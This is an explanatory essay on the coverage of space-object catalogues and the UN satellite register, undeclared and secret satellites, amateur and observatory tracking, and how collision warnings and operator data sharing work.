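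Coverage can fall this steeply because small fragments are so much more numerous. In the 1970s Dale Bess, one of the Langley researchers, fired pellets at simulated spacecraft and counted the pieces. He found that for every tenfold decrease in diameter, the number of fragments rose by a factor of 10^2.5, or about 316. At that rate, halving the diameter multiplies the number by 2^2.5, so there would be about 5.7 times as many fragments larger than 10 cm as larger than 20 cm. A catalogue that listed 95% of the fragments above 20 cm and none of the smaller ones would contain only 17% of all those above 10 cm. The real proportions are different, partly because air drag removes small fragments faster, but the rule shows how a catalogue could be almost complete at 20 cm and only half complete at 10 cm.

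The 10 cm limit was approximate. Few objects in the catalogue had a radar cross-section (the area their echo suggests) of less than about 0.01 square metres. A sphere with that cross-section would be about 11 cm across, but an irregular fragment can give a much stronger or weaker echo depending on its orientation. The Council gave only a range, 10 to 30 cm, for the size of the smallest catalogued objects at altitudes below about 2,000 km. At 5,000 km, the smallest objects that radar could detect were about a metre across. Telescopes could track metre-wide objects in geostationary orbit, but the catalogue did not include all of them.

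The Council also compared the US catalogue with the Russian military's. The two generally matched for low-orbit objects larger than 50 cm, and the US catalogue was more complete for those between 10 and 50 cm. Each network routinely tracked some objects that were missing from the other's catalogue.

Two lists can in principle be used to estimate the total number of objects, including those missing from both. If one list has *a* entries, the other has *b*, and *m* objects are on both, the total is roughly *ab*/*m*. With lists of 5,000 and 4,000 and 3,800 objects in common, that comes to about 5,260. But the formula assumes that an object missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. The US and Russian networks both used long-wavelength radars with similar limits, so neither could detect most small fragments. The formula would have left out nearly all of those fragments,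 making the estimated total too low.

In the most recent figures, the US catalogue again covers about half of the objects larger than 10 cm, with 35,211 entries against ESA's estimate of 68,450 (51%). Coverage of debris is much lower. The catalogue includes nearly all the satellites and rocket bodies in orbit, 22,668 of them. Excluding these leaves about 45,800 other objects larger than 10 cm, of which the catalogue lists about 12,500, or 27%. The recent surge in satellite launches has raised the overall percentage but not the share of debris that is catalogued.

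The 27% figure is rough. ESA's total comes from a statistical model and includes high orbits where sensors can follow only large objects, so coverage in low orbit is probably better. Coverage of debris rises to about 54% if we use ESA's count of about 47,360 objects across several surveillance networks instead of the US catalogue's count.

The catalogue's coverage quickly becomes negligible for objects smaller than 10 cm. Portree and Loftus cite late-1990s estimates of about 20 untrackable objects of 1 cm, and nearly 10,000 of 1 mm, for every object that could be tracked. On these estimates, the catalogue listed about 5% of objects down to 1 cm and 0.01% of those down to 1 mm. Almost any figure for its coverage is therefore defensible if no minimum size is stated.

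### Exploding rockets and the belief that NORAD tracked everything

Kessler recalls that before the PARCS tests, the public and senior officials at NASA and the Defense Department believed NORAD was tracking every artificial object in space. Early studies of collision risk made much the same assumption. A 1967 NASA study for the Apollo programme stated that fragments too small to track were "an insignificant increase in the total number of objects" and could be left out of the calculation. In 1974 the Langley researchers made the first prediction of the number of millimetre-sized pieces, which was only 2.5 times the catalogued population.

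The gap was less than 20%, but that was enough to disprove the belief. In 1977 Christopher Kraft, director of NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston, was sceptical of Kessler's warnings because they were largely theoretical. The PARCS results persuaded him there was a problem. In March 1979 he told Kessler's team to continue, and that October NASA headquarters gave them $70,000, the centre's first money specifically for debris research.

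People were also wrong about where the debris came from. American rockets were a major source, but few people suspected it at the time. In 1978 William Brown of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, wrote to Kessler that Soviet "killer satellites" were killing the future of space.

The evidence was already in the catalogue, but NORAD kept no record of the breakups that had produced the objects it listed. John Gabbard, who worked there, kept one unofficially. He also devised a chart, now called a Gabbard plot, that shows the highest and lowest points of each fragment's orbit against the time the fragment takes to complete it. An explosion pushes some pieces forward, which raises the far side of their orbits, and others backward, which lowers it. Because every piece still passes through the height of the explosion, the points on the chart form a lopsided X, with the original object near the crossing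 point.

Gabbard explained to Kessler how cataloguing worked and how to identify fragments. Kessler had no access to a computer database, so he took a random sample of about 100 objects, or 4% of a limited list, and traced each to the rocket that had launched it. He concluded that six launches of the American Delta rocket accounted for 20% of all catalogued objects. With a sample that small, the true share could easily have been anywhere from 12% to 28%. Kessler's 2009 essay on the history of the subject attributes 42% of catalogued objects to 19 explosions of American upper stages.

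The catalogue was therefore complete enough to identify the main source of debris, despite the missing objects. Each big explosion had left dozens or hundreds of pieces large enough to track, and these were already listed, but nobody had grouped them by cause.

The discovery led to a simple fix. The Delta's second stage carried fuel and oxidiser, which ignite on contact, in one tank divided by a wall. Heat from the sun could crack the wall months or years after launch. From August 1981, operators restarted the engine after releasing the satellite to burn off the leftover propellant. Kessler wrote in 1993 that no Delta second stage launched since 1981 had exploded in orbit.

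Brown was partly right about the Soviet weapons. Kessler's 1984 briefing attributes 49% of the tracked population to breakups, and 93% of those fragments to 23 events. Eight of the events were Soviet satellite tests, and another four were also Soviet. Of the remaining 11, seven were Delta explosions and four involved other American objects.

### Immediate hazard and long-term growth

Most of the missing objects are small, and how much they matter depends on the danger being considered. Small debris causes most of the immediate hazard to a working satellite. Large objects, most of which are in the catalogue, control how fast debris will accumulate over the following decades.

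The long-term argument goes back to the 1978 paper by Kessler and his NASA colleague Burton Cour-Palais, *Collision Frequency of Artificial Satellites*. They did not need to assume that the catalogue was missing anything. They took a sample of 125 objects to represent the 3,866 on the list and worked out how densely these filled space at each altitude. For a region of volume *U*, the expected number of collisions a year is

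½ *S*² *v* *σ* *U*

where *S* is the number of objects per unit of volume, *v* is their typical relative speed and *σ* is the area within which two objects will hit each other. They calculated a rate of 0.013 collisions a year, or one every 77 years. Because *S* is squared, doubling the number of objects makes collisions four times as frequent. Kessler and Cour-Palais predicted that collisions between catalogued objects would become an important source of debris by about 2000. By 2009 the catalogue had more than tripled, and Kessler put the rate at 0.13 a year.

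Uncatalogued objects did affect the calculation, through the size estimates. Kessler and Cour-Palais took the number of objects from the catalogue but based their average size on PARCS data. Kessler and colleagues later concluded that this average was probably too low for the purpose, because it included small objects that the radar had detected but that were not in the catalogue. With NORAD's own size data, the collision area would have been about 50% larger and the forecast closer to the four accidental collisions observed by 2009.

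In 1991 Kessler examined the effect of the uncatalogued half of the objects. Objects larger than 10 cm account for more than 99% of the mass and surface area in orbit, so collisions among them determine how quickly new fragments form. Adding the uncatalogued objects would double the density but lower the average size and the average number of fragments per collision, so a region could hold more objects before debris began to grow on its own. Kessler concluded that the missing objects would change the result by less than a factor of two.

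That is still a substantial correction, and objects just above 10 cm can harm the long-term environment. Ground and orbital tests suggest that a satellite shatters if hit with at least 40 joules per gram of its mass. A 1 kg fragment, about the average for the 10 to 20 cm range, carries 50 million joules at 10 km/s, enough to shatter a 1,250 kg satellite. Many fragments are lighter than this, or would hit only an antenna or a solar panel. NASA's model predicted that 45% of collisions between catalogued objects would be catastrophic.

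The catalogue comes much closer to being adequate for deciding what to remove from orbit, because almost all the candidates are large enough to be in it already. Kessler and colleagues ranked dead satellites and rocket bodies by mass times probability of collision. In their 2010 projections, removing the five highest-ranked objects a year would stop the number of catalogued fragments from growing, if 90% of new satellites and rocket stages left orbit on time.

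The catalogue is much less useful to someone designing a spacecraft. In June 1983 a speck of titanium-rich paint 0.2 mm across left a 4 mm pit in a window of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and NASA had to spend more than $50,000 to replace the window. To design the shielding for its planned space station, NASA relied on an estimate of small debris that Kessler had made in 1984 from the few measurements available. By 1987 his team knew that the telescopes had been detecting much larger objects than the team had thought, so the estimate was too low. The space station programme did not agree to change the estimate until 1991.

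## Objects that states do not declare or do not show

The gaps described so far came from weak sensors, slow analysis and low priorities, but governments also leave things out on purpose. They omit some satellites from the UN register and describe many others in entries that reveal almost nothing. The US military also withholds the orbits of hundreds of objects in its public catalogue. Secrecy has hidden what satellites do much better than it has hidden their existence or orbits. Governments are known to have hidden a satellite altogether in very few cases, and outsiders have worked out some of the withheld orbits.

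### What the Registration Convention requires

The UN General Assembly first asked states to report their launches in 1961, and the United States sent the first list, of 72 objects, the following year. The Registration Convention of 1975 made reporting a treaty obligation when it took effect in September 1976, and 63 states had ratified it by early 2017. Each of these states must keep a national registry and report every object on it to the UN. For each object, they must give the designation, the launching state or states, the launch details, the general function and the basic orbit, which includes the period, inclination (tilt to the equator), apogee (highest point) and perigee (lowest point).

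The orbital figures are less informative than they look. A full description of an orbit needs six numbers and the time at which they applied. The convention asks for four, and one of these is nearly redundant, because the period follows from the average height:

*T* = 2π√(*a*³/*μ*)

Here *a* is the Earth's radius plus the average of apogee and perigee, and *μ* is a constant for the Earth's gravity, about 398,600 km³/s². The United States gives its military and intelligence satellites numbered names, such as USA 499. A filing that the United Nations published in 2025 lists that satellite's apogee as 325 km and its perigee as 281 km. The formula gives a period of 90.58 minutes, and the filing lists 90.57.

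The register gives the size, shape and tilt of a satellite's orbit, but not which way the orbit's plane faces or where along the orbit the satellite is. *The need to improve registration practices* (Masson-Zwaan, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the register is useful for identifying objects but not for managing traffic in real time.

The convention does not specify when the orbital figures should apply. *Critical issues related to registration of space objects* (Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell, 2018) describes how the United States has used this loophole. It registered the secret satellite USA 197 in an orbit of 918 by 36,319 km. The satellite was in that orbit only briefly, while still attached to its rocket, which released it a few hours later in quite a different orbit. According to the paper, this is standard practice for classified US satellites, and no other state seems to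 do it. Some errors look careless, such as the figures for several US military satellites that appear to be in nautical miles instead of kilometres.

States must send the information "as soon as practicable", and each decides for itself what that means. Jakhu and colleagues found that registration usually took one to two years, and that about 140 satellites had waited ten years or more. They argue that with the internet it should take hours or days. Some registries have set firmer limits. The European Space Agency allows itself a month, and China's rules allow 60 days between domestic registration and notifying the UN.

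The United States takes longer than that to register its satellites. The United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration* (2025) contains the US filing for May and June 2025. Satellites launched on 2 May entered the register on 3 October, and the UN distributed the document on 23 December. However, ESA reports that the usual delay is getting shorter and that states are registering some old satellites retrospectively.

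States are vaguest about what their satellites do. The United States described a photographic reconnaissance satellite launched in August 2013 as a spacecraft for practical uses of space technology "such as weather or communications". The Soviet Union used to describe its military satellites as investigating the upper atmosphere and outer space. Russia now writes that they are for assignments on behalf of the Ministry of Defence, which admits that they are military but still does not say what they do. China registered the military satellite Yaogan 19 only as "remote sensing". France was an exception and registered its Elisa satellites as listening devices.

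American practice has not changed much since then. A 2025 filing lists 46 satellites, USA 499 to USA 544, launched on three rockets that April. It gives their orbits but describes their function only by the letter C, the code for "practical applications and uses of space technology such as weather or communications". The Starlink internet satellites in the same filing have the same code.

The convention sets no penalty for false, late or missing entries, and provides no way to verify entries or settle disputes about them. Failing to register a satellite still breaches international law, but the UN only records what states send. In January 2013 North Korea registered a satellite that it said would survey crops, forests and natural disasters. The UN seems to have recorded the entry without inquiry, even though Security Council resolutions arguably prohibited the launch.

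The UN also depends on states to report what happens to a satellite after launch. China had registered the weather satellite that it destroyed in a weapons test in January 2007, but as of 2018 it had not reported that the satellite was gone or that there was any debris. When the United States shot down one of its own satellites in 2008, it reported that the satellite was no longer in orbit but did not say why.

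### Disputes over who should register a satellite

Many objects go unregistered for reasons other than secrecy. Only a "launching state" may register an object, which the convention defines as any state that launches it, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or facility. One satellite can easily have four launching states. They are supposed to agree on which one will register it, and sometimes none does. A company cannot register its own satellite with the UN and has to rely on a government.

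Intelsat, originally an intergovernmental organisation, launched 28 satellites between 1981 and 1998 that nobody registered. It had never accepted the convention's obligations, but the United States, its host country, apparently considered the satellites Intelsat's responsibility. Britain took a similar position on satellites belonging to Inmarsat, a London-based organisation that later became a private company.

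Sales and transfers can also make it unclear which state should register a satellite. The Dutch company New Skies took delivery of two satellites in orbit in 2002. The Netherlands accepted responsibility for operating them but denied that it had to register them, because the company had received them only after launch. Jakhu and colleagues think the Netherlands was probably a launching state, since the company had procured the launches. In 1996, a Swedish company bought a British satellite in orbit, but Sweden had played no part in the launch. Under the convention only a launching state can register an object, so Sweden would have had to assume that status after the launch.

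Other transfers have gone smoothly. When Hong Kong returned to China in 1997, Britain told the UN that it was removing three satellites from its registry, and China registered them in similar wording. A fourth, AsiaSat 3, was apparently overlooked in the transition.

A state can register a satellite without settling whether it is legally a launching State. In its 2025 filing, the United States notes that it is "not necessarily a launching State" for everything it registers. This gets more satellites onto the list but leaves open who would be liable if one caused damage.

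### How complete the register is

The register covers about 90% of satellites and other spacecraft, by the most recent published count.

| Launches | Date of count | Launched | Registered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To end of 2014 | July 2017 | 7,113 | 6,728 | 94.6% |
| To end of 2016 | December 2017 | 7,575 | 7,106 | 93.8% |
| To mid-2024 | June 2024 | About 18,500 | About 16,500 | About 89% |

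The first row comes from Jakhu and colleagues, and the second from an update by McDowell, Jakhu and Jasani, in *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations*. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues used the online index kept by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) for the third. The third row has about 10,900 more launched objects and 9,400 more registered objects than the second, a ratio of 86%. This is only a rough guide to recent compliance, because the compilers may have counted different things and some of the newest satellites were not yet overdue for registration.

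Coverage always looks worst for recent launches because entries are added late. In July 2017, UNOOSA's public pages included only 35% of the satellites launched in 2015, 15% of those from 2016 and none from 2017. As in the US catalogue, this delay makes the latest figures misleading about the trend.

Compliance varies widely between states. At the end of 2017, 14 governments, including those of Iran, Singapore and Switzerland, had registered none of their combined 45 satellites. Israel had registered two and left at least 16 unregistered. The United States had the most unregistered satellites. Of 326 unregistered satellites launched before 2014, 114 were American, 34 Chinese and 27 Russian or Soviet. But the United States had also launched far more satellites than most countries, so these figures do not show that it had the worst compliance.

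By June 2024 the United States had registered 9,621 objects, Russia and the Soviet Union 3,706, China 733 and the European Space Agency 77. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues do not say how many objects each had launched, so these totals do not show what share each had registered.

The reasons for the gaps are harder to establish than their size. *Unregistered Satellites*, a table that accompanies the December 2017 update, sorts all 469 unregistered satellites by suspected reason. It attributes 140 to accidents, 76 to disputes over responsibility and 66 to states that were not taking part at the time. In another 87 cases, the launching state apparently thought that the object did not need registering. Most of the rest were late or came from states that registered only occasionally.

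Only 20 of the omissions, about 4%, were probably deliberate. Eight were Soviet satellites from the early space age: six failed planetary probes that the Soviet Union never acknowledged and two weapons tests. Another eight were Chinese, including two military satellites. The accidental omissions include 11 Soviet satellites from the summer of 1970, whose registration document seems to have gone missing, and 21 American satellites from two months in 2013, which the United States apparently forgot to register.

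The 4% is best treated as a minimum, because the compilers could classify only satellites they knew about, and the table omits any that a government hid completely. The categories are also the compilers' guesses at motive.

Some omissions conceal little. Iridium 33, an American communications satellite launched on a foreign rocket, was not on the register when it collided with a dead Russian satellite in 2009. The United States had apparently left it out by mistake, and its ownership was never in doubt.

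Outsiders can measure the register's coverage only because other lists exist. Jakhu and colleagues compared the UN documents with the US catalogue, published information and astronomers' observations. UNOOSA similarly uses the US catalogue, the European Space Agency's database, news reports and blogs to name the unregistered satellites in its index, which marks registered and unregistered objects in different colours.

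### What the US catalogue withholds

The public US catalogue lists most American military satellites but withholds their orbits. An entry typically has a number, an international designation and a country, while the orbital figures are blank. Wikipedia's claim that the catalogue left these satellites out is less well supported, since Kessler's 2009 essay, cited in that passage, contains no such statement.

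CelesTrak counts 818 restricted objects, 2.3% of the catalogue. A third of them are rocket bodies and debris, presumably because a discarded stage often stays near the orbit where it released its satellite. It is not always easy to explain why an object is restricted. Phillips and Kulichenko, in *Tracking unknown satellites*, point to a Japanese rocket stage, number 41941, whose orbit is missing.

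It is less clear when the military began withholding orbits. Object 23609, whose orbit is withheld, was launched in 1995, but the military could have stopped publishing its orbit at any time since. In a 1990 account of the catalogue, Jackson remarked that its keepers respected owners' confidentiality. This is consistent with withholding orbits, but too general to establish which ones they withheld at the time.

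According to *Unregistered Satellites*, the United States had catalogued six manoeuvring military spacecraft as debris by the end of 2016. The country registered four of them with the UN, also as debris, and did not register the other two. Outsiders discovered the deception by watching the objects change orbit, which debris cannot do under its own power.

The evidence that the catalogue left out any US satellite entirely is much weaker. The table lists one candidate, a highly secret satellite called Prowler, supposedly launched in 1990. The compilers call it "rumoured" and cite the amateur satellite observer Ted Molczan. Prowler may well have existed, but a single rumoured case does not support the claim that the catalogue generally omitted military spacecraft.

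The American government is not always consistent about what is secret, perhaps because the military keeps the catalogue while the State Department keeps the national registry and reports to the UN. In late June 2025 a US space tug near geostationary orbit released a small satellite, USA 548. Jonathan's Space Report described its orbit as secret in July, but the filing that the UN distributed in December gave it as 35,598 by 35,587 km, at an inclination of 4.53 degrees.

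That disclosure was partial. The filing gives no longitude, so an observer would know the satellite's altitude but not which part of the sky to search. With the registered period of 1,426.18 minutes, USA 548 orbits slightly faster than the Earth turns and drifts east by about 2.5 degrees a day. In two months it could drift more than a third of the way around the planet.

### Who fills the gaps

Amateurs have long tracked satellites whose orbits the United States withholds. An observer times a satellite's passage between known stars to get its direction at that moment, and can calculate its orbit from enough such measurements taken on different passes or from different places. Orbital Focus' *International Spaceflight Facts and Figures* uses amateur observations where no official orbit is available. Mike McCants, one of the amateurs, issues updated orbits almost daily.

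Jonathan McDowell's catalogue combines these observations with the official list. *The General Catalog of Space Objects (GCAT)* describes its other sources, which include press kits, historical archives and occasional "harrassing phone calls" to people who worked on the missions. McDowell includes objects that mission documents show must exist, even if nobody has tracked them. The US catalogue usually requires tracking, so his covers more discarded parts in high orbits and deep space.

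McDowell has also audited the UN register since the 1990s, and for many years he published the results as *Unregistered Satellites Hall of Shame*. Despite the title, he attributes most of the omissions to administrative oversight or confusion about which state was responsible.

Other countries' lists have different gaps, so a satellite that one country hides may appear on another's list. Phillips and Kulichenko describe a Russian catalogue, compiled by the Vimpel corporation and the Keldysh Institute, that mostly covers objects taking more than 200 minutes to circle the Earth. It appears to include objects of any nationality, though Phillips and Kulichenko had not checked this. Another Russian list, from Kazan Federal University, gives no orbits for satellites belonging to Russia and its former Soviet partners.

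Combining the lists can also reveal objects that nobody is hiding. ESA merges the American and Vimpel data with historical British tables, and its list had 44,964 objects at the end of 2025. About a quarter were unidentified, most of them in high orbits. Other networks and companies reported 79 fragments from three break-ups in 2025, but the US catalogue contained only two of them. Weak sensors or slow cataloguing could easily explain the difference. ESA's yearly report deliberately leaves out who owns individual objects.

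Commercial companies publish less about secret satellites than their sensors might allow. LeoLabs and another American firm, Numerica, leave out the orbits that the US military withholds. Phillips and Kulichenko suspect that the firms do not want to offend the government. A Chinese firm, Space Mapper, advertises orbital data for "all space objects". That is a sales claim, but a Chinese company has less reason to follow American wishes. Europe's joint surveillance programme also has a catalogue, but Phillips and Kulichenko say only that part of it may one day be public.

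None of these outsiders has a formal role in checking what states declare. Jakhu and colleagues propose an international system that would pool data from civilian satellites. Imaging satellites could monitor launch sites for preparations, and weather satellites could detect the infrared glow of rocket exhaust. Timing is the main difficulty, because a weather satellite in geostationary orbit records an image about every 15 minutes, while detecting launches reliably would require an image every few minutes. Several countries would therefore have to share their data. The system would detect undeclared launches, but not an extra satellite hidden on a declared launch.

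### How a Ukrainian observatory found unlisted objects

The Mykolaiv Astronomical Observatory in Ukraine belongs to a network of telescopes that has tracked satellites since 2012. Its staff searched for objects missing from the public catalogues, and Phillips and Kulichenko describe the search in unusual detail.

They started with long, narrow orbits, some tilted at about 63 degrees to the equator. A satellite in this tilted orbit spends most of its time high over the northern hemisphere, which suits communications and surveillance. It is hard to track because its lowest point is often over the southern oceans, where there are few radars. By the time it comes into view from the north, it is so far away that only a sensitive telescope can detect it.

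The observers then had to decide where to point the telescope. Two methods narrowed the search, though neither was certain to find the object. One was to take the orbit of a known satellite and rotate its plane around the Earth's axis, on the theory that similar missions leave objects in similar orbits. The other was to take an old orbit of a lost object and calculate where it should be now.

When the observers detected an object, they compared it with satellites already on file. The United States withholds the orbits of some satellites, so the observers regularly tracked some of these themselves to avoid mistaking one for a new discovery. The observatory's network publishes several of these orbits, including those of object 23609 and USA 184.

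An object that matched nothing got the temporary number 99999 while the observers collected enough measurements to calculate its orbit. They then tried to match it with objects that others had seen and lost. The Earth's equatorial bulge makes the plane of an orbit turn slowly around the planet's axis, at a rate of roughly

−(3/2) *J*₂ (*R*/*p*)² *n* cos *i*

where *J*₂ (about 0.00108) measures the bulge, *R* is the Earth's radius, *p* describes the size and shape of the orbit, *n* is the satellite's average angular speed and *i* is its inclination. For a typical twelve-hour orbit of this kind, that comes to about 0.15 degrees a day, or 55 degrees a year. The observers plotted the direction of the new object's plane over time and found that it lined up with old data for an unidentified object, number 90103, that nobody had tracked for a long time. They concluded that the two were probably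 the same.

By the time of writing, the observatory had found five objects that seemed to be in no other catalogue, and had good orbits for four. Phillips and Kulichenko think these are probably debris, such as instrument covers and parts left over from launches to geostationary orbit. They also note that 90103 turns at nearly the same rate as the secret satellite 23609, which might mean that both came from the same launch. This is weak evidence, because unrelated objects in similar orbits can turn at similar rates. Phillips and Kulichenko say they would have to compare many more objects before concluding that the two share a launch.

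Others may already know of the five objects, since some companies' catalogues are closed to the public and the US military keeps a separate list of analyst objects. But the observatory showed that a small team with a good telescope can publish orbits that the US military withholds and find objects missing from the public lists.

### Existence, location, ownership and function

A government can try to hide four things about a satellite: that it exists, where it is, whose it is and what it does.

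| Hidden information | Example | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Prowler, 1990 | Rumours of a satellite missing from the catalogue |
| Location | USA 184 | Its orbit, which the Ukrainian network publishes |
| Ownership | Payload of an Electron rocket, 2025 | Its orbit and a likely owner |
| Function | USA 499 to USA 544 | Only a broad category, from the UN register |

A satellite's existence is hard to hide because a rocket launch is conspicuous and several countries can track whatever reaches orbit. A government has a better chance of hiding a satellite if it releases it as an extra object during a publicly known launch, or passes it off as debris. The known examples may make concealment look harder than it is, because they are all cases in which somebody noticed something. An AI operator, by contrast, can start a system without anything as visible as a launch.

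Withholding an orbit probably hides little from a major rival. Russia has its own surveillance radars and telescopes, and China tracks satellites too. The secrecy affects the public, smaller countries and commercial operators more, because they depend on the American data. It may also hide a satellite for a while after it manoeuvres, since observers have to find it again before they can publish a new orbit.

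This protection reduces safety. McDowell considers classified orbits dangerous when operators of large satellite fleets are constantly manoeuvring around one another. He also thinks classified orbits would be unacceptable if an international body took over the tracking.

A satellite's owner can stay hidden even when its orbit is public. In November 2025 the US military catalogued the secret payload of an Electron rocket in an orbit of 468 by 477 km, with an inclination of 42 degrees. McDowell (2025) suggested that it might belong to the American imaging company BlackSky, which had used that inclination before. Two other Electron customers had also used it, so the orbit narrowed the possibilities but did not identify the owner.

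Some satellites go unidentified even though nobody is trying to keep their owners secret. McDowell counted 119 small satellites that trackers could not tell apart, because the satellites had failed or their owners had not bothered to identify them. The UN register is of limited help here, even though UNOOSA describes its purpose as answering the question "who owns what in space?" An owner who cannot pick out a satellite among the tracked objects cannot give the UN its exact orbit.

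States have been most successful at hiding what their satellites do. An orbit gives some clues to function, since a low orbit suits detailed photography and a high, elongated one suits communications in the far north. But observers cannot work out from an orbit how sharp a satellite's pictures are or whose signals it intercepts. Jakhu and colleagues note that the capabilities of many military satellites are still closely guarded, even though outsiders know that the satellites exist and often know their orbits. Frank declarations would therefore help most if they covered function. Yet up to 2018, by their account, no party to the convention had described any of its satellites as having a military function, and the most that some had done was name their defence ministries.

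## From a list of objects to collision warnings

A complete list of objects would not prevent collisions by itself. To protect a satellite, its operator also needs a current orbit for each object that might hit it, an estimate of that orbit's possible error, and notice of any manoeuvre the other owner is planning. The operator also needs someone to contact, and someone has to be ready to move a satellite. Of these, the public US catalogue supplies only the orbits, and it lacks current ones for lost and restricted objects.

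### How a warning works

The process starts with an ephemeris, a forecast of where a satellite will be over the next few days. The *Space Safety Platform Documentation* from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, advises operators to track their spacecraft with onboard satellite navigation, predict their paths and broadcast the predictions. The owner of a working satellite usually knows its position better than any radar operator does, and only the owner knows when its engine will next fire.

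Analysts then screen the forecast against everything else in orbit. NASA describes this process for its own spacecraft in an agreement with the imaging company Maxar. Analysts at Vandenberg compare each ephemeris with the high-accuracy catalogue, a more precise version of the public list, and look for approaches that meet NASA's criteria. Screening all 17,400 active satellites in the catalogue against every other object in it would cover about 460 million pairs. Software can dismiss most of these at once because the two orbits never reach the same height.

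If two paths come close, the operator receives a conjunction data message. It gives the time of the approach, the expected miss distance, the relative speed and the uncertainty in each object's position. From these figures the operator can estimate the probability of a collision. If the error is about the same in every direction, the probability is roughly

(*R*²/2*σ*²) × e^(−*d*²/2*σ*²)

where *R* is the combined radius of the two objects, *σ* is the typical error in the forecast and *d* is the predicted miss distance.

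Suppose the combined radius is 5 m and the forecast is for a direct hit, so *d* is zero. The chance of a collision is 1 in 800 if the typical error is 100 m, but 1 in 80,000 if it is 1 km. Many operators move a satellite when the probability exceeds about 1 in 10,000, so they would act on the first forecast but not the second. With errors above about 350 m, no approach between these two objects could reach the threshold, so poor data can make a dangerous approach look safe.

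Most alarms disappear as new observations arrive, so operators tend to wait before deciding whether to move a satellite. But the later they move it, the more fuel they need. If a satellite changes its speed by *v*, after a time *t* it will be about 3*vt* ahead of or behind where it would have been. A change of 1 cm/s made a day in advance shifts it by about 2.6 km. With three hours' notice, the same shift requires a change of 8 cm/s.

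If both satellites can manoeuvre, the operators also have to agree which one will move, because two satellites that dodge independently may steer into each other. The operator that moves its satellite should first screen the new path for other close approaches.

### The collisions of 2009 and 2021

In its December 2021 newsletter, NASA listed five confirmed accidental collisions between catalogued objects:

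| Date | First object | Second object | Fragments catalogued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 1991 | Cosmos 1934 | Debris from a 1977 launch | 3 |
| 24 July 1996 | Cerise (working) | Fragment from a 1986 launch | 2 |
| 17 January 2005 | Rocket stage from a 1974 launch | Fragment from a 1999 launch | 7 |
| 10 February 2009 | Iridium 33 (working) | Cosmos 2251 | 2,370 |
| 18 March 2021 | YunHai 1-02 (working) | Debris from a 1996 launch | 37 |

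In 2009, two satellites that the catalogue had listed for more than a decade collided 789 km above Siberia. Iridium 33 was a 560 kg communications satellite. Cosmos 2251 was a 950 kg Russian military satellite that had gone out of service in 1995 and had no engine. A direct hit at their closing speed of 11.7 km/s carries about 40,000 joules for every gram of the heavier satellite, a thousand times the energy needed to shatter a spacecraft. In February 2024, the catalogue still listed 1,128 pieces of the two satellites in orbit.

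Only Iridium could have moved its satellite, and the public forecast gave it little reason to. CelesTrak predicted that the two satellites would miss each other by 584 m. In June 2007 John Campbell of Iridium had told a forum that the company was struggling to handle about 400 reports a week of approaches within 5 km. If the predicted misses were spread evenly over a circle of that radius, five or six a week would have been closer than 584 m, so the forecast for 10 February would not have stood out.

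Campbell estimated the risk of collision at one in 50 million per approach, which looks optimistic. Under the same assumption that misses are evenly spread, a combined radius of 5 m gives a risk of about one in a million. At 400 approaches a week, that is about one collision every 48 years. Even this higher risk would not have justified moving satellites hundreds of times a week.

Iridium lacked precise orbital data. Orbits in the public catalogue could easily be a kilometre off, so even a forecast of a direct hit would have seemed a tolerable risk. The US military had better orbits, but it routinely screened only a limited group of priority spacecraft, which did not include Iridium's. Nobody compared the best available orbits for the two satellites and gave the result to Iridium, the only company that could act on it.

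In 2021 the list itself was probably the problem. YunHai 1-02, a Chinese weather satellite launched in September 2019, broke up on 18 March 2021, and at first an explosion seemed possible. That August, Jonathan McDowell noticed that the US military had added a note, "Collided with satellite", to its entry for object 48078, a small piece of debris from the Zenit-2 rocket that launched the Russian spy satellite Cosmos 2333 in September 1996.

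NASA calls the fragment "a tracked object" but does not say when it entered the catalogue. Its number is higher than YunHai 1-02's, which is 44547, and numbers run roughly in the order of identification, so the fragment almost certainly entered after September 2019, some 23 years after its launch. McDowell found only one set of orbital data for it, which The Independent's *Chinese military satellite damaged by Soviet rocket* dates to 16 March 2021, two days before the breakup. According to Live Science, he wrote on Twitter that the military "probably only spotted it in the data after it collided".

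That is the most likely explanation, but the date does not prove it. The date of an orbit shows when its figures apply, not when analysts calculated them. They could have calculated this one months later from stored observations, or just before the collision. Sensors may also have detected the fragment for years as an uncorrelated target. If McDowell is right, the fragment was catalogued only after the collision, and nobody could have warned the Chinese operator.

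McDowell estimated that the fragment was 10 to 50 cm wide, so it may have been well above the minimum size the catalogue usually covers. Better screening of the listed objects would have helped Iridium, but protecting YunHai 1-02 would have required earlier detection or faster cataloguing.

### How rival operators came to share data

After the 2009 collision, the US military extended its screening to active satellites in general and began sending free warnings to their operators, including Chinese and Russian ones. This made the catalogue far more useful to companies. But the military still had to estimate the path of any satellite whose owner did not supply it, and an unannounced manoeuvre could make the estimate useless within hours.

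Commercial operators began to fill this gap themselves. In 2009 three competitors, Intelsat, SES and Inmarsat, founded the Space Data Association. Members send their satellites' positions and planned manoeuvres to a shared centre, which checks for close approaches and keeps contact details for each operator. The association's agreements restrict how members can use one another's data, so a company can share its plans for safety without giving them to rivals for commercial use.

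SpaceX shares its data more openly. It operates more than 11,000 Starlink satellites and publishes their predicted paths every hour, according to *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (WFTV, 2026). *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that the satellites made over 355,000 avoidance manoeuvres in a year. That is about one per satellite every 11 days, so other operators need frequent updates to know where the satellites are going.

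SpaceX also observes other objects with its Stargaze system, which uses the star trackers on Starlink satellites. Star trackers are cameras that work out which way a satellite is pointing. SpaceX reports more than 30 million detections a day but acknowledges that Stargaze does not track every object in the public radar catalogues (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog*, 2026). The company says it can return screening results within minutes, compared with several hours for most services (Breaking Defense, 2026). It opened the service to outside operators on 25 August 2026 (donmcgee, *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators*, 2026).

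The European Union has its own warning service, EU SST, which uses its members' sensors. The EU is also buying a new platform for traffic coordination, described in EUSPA's *Space Traffic Coordination Platform (STCP)*. Having several services protects operators if one fails, but two services can give different warnings about the same approach. The US Office of Space Commerce says in *TraCSS Frequently Asked Questions* that it is working with EU SST on common standards, including the thresholds for notifying operators.

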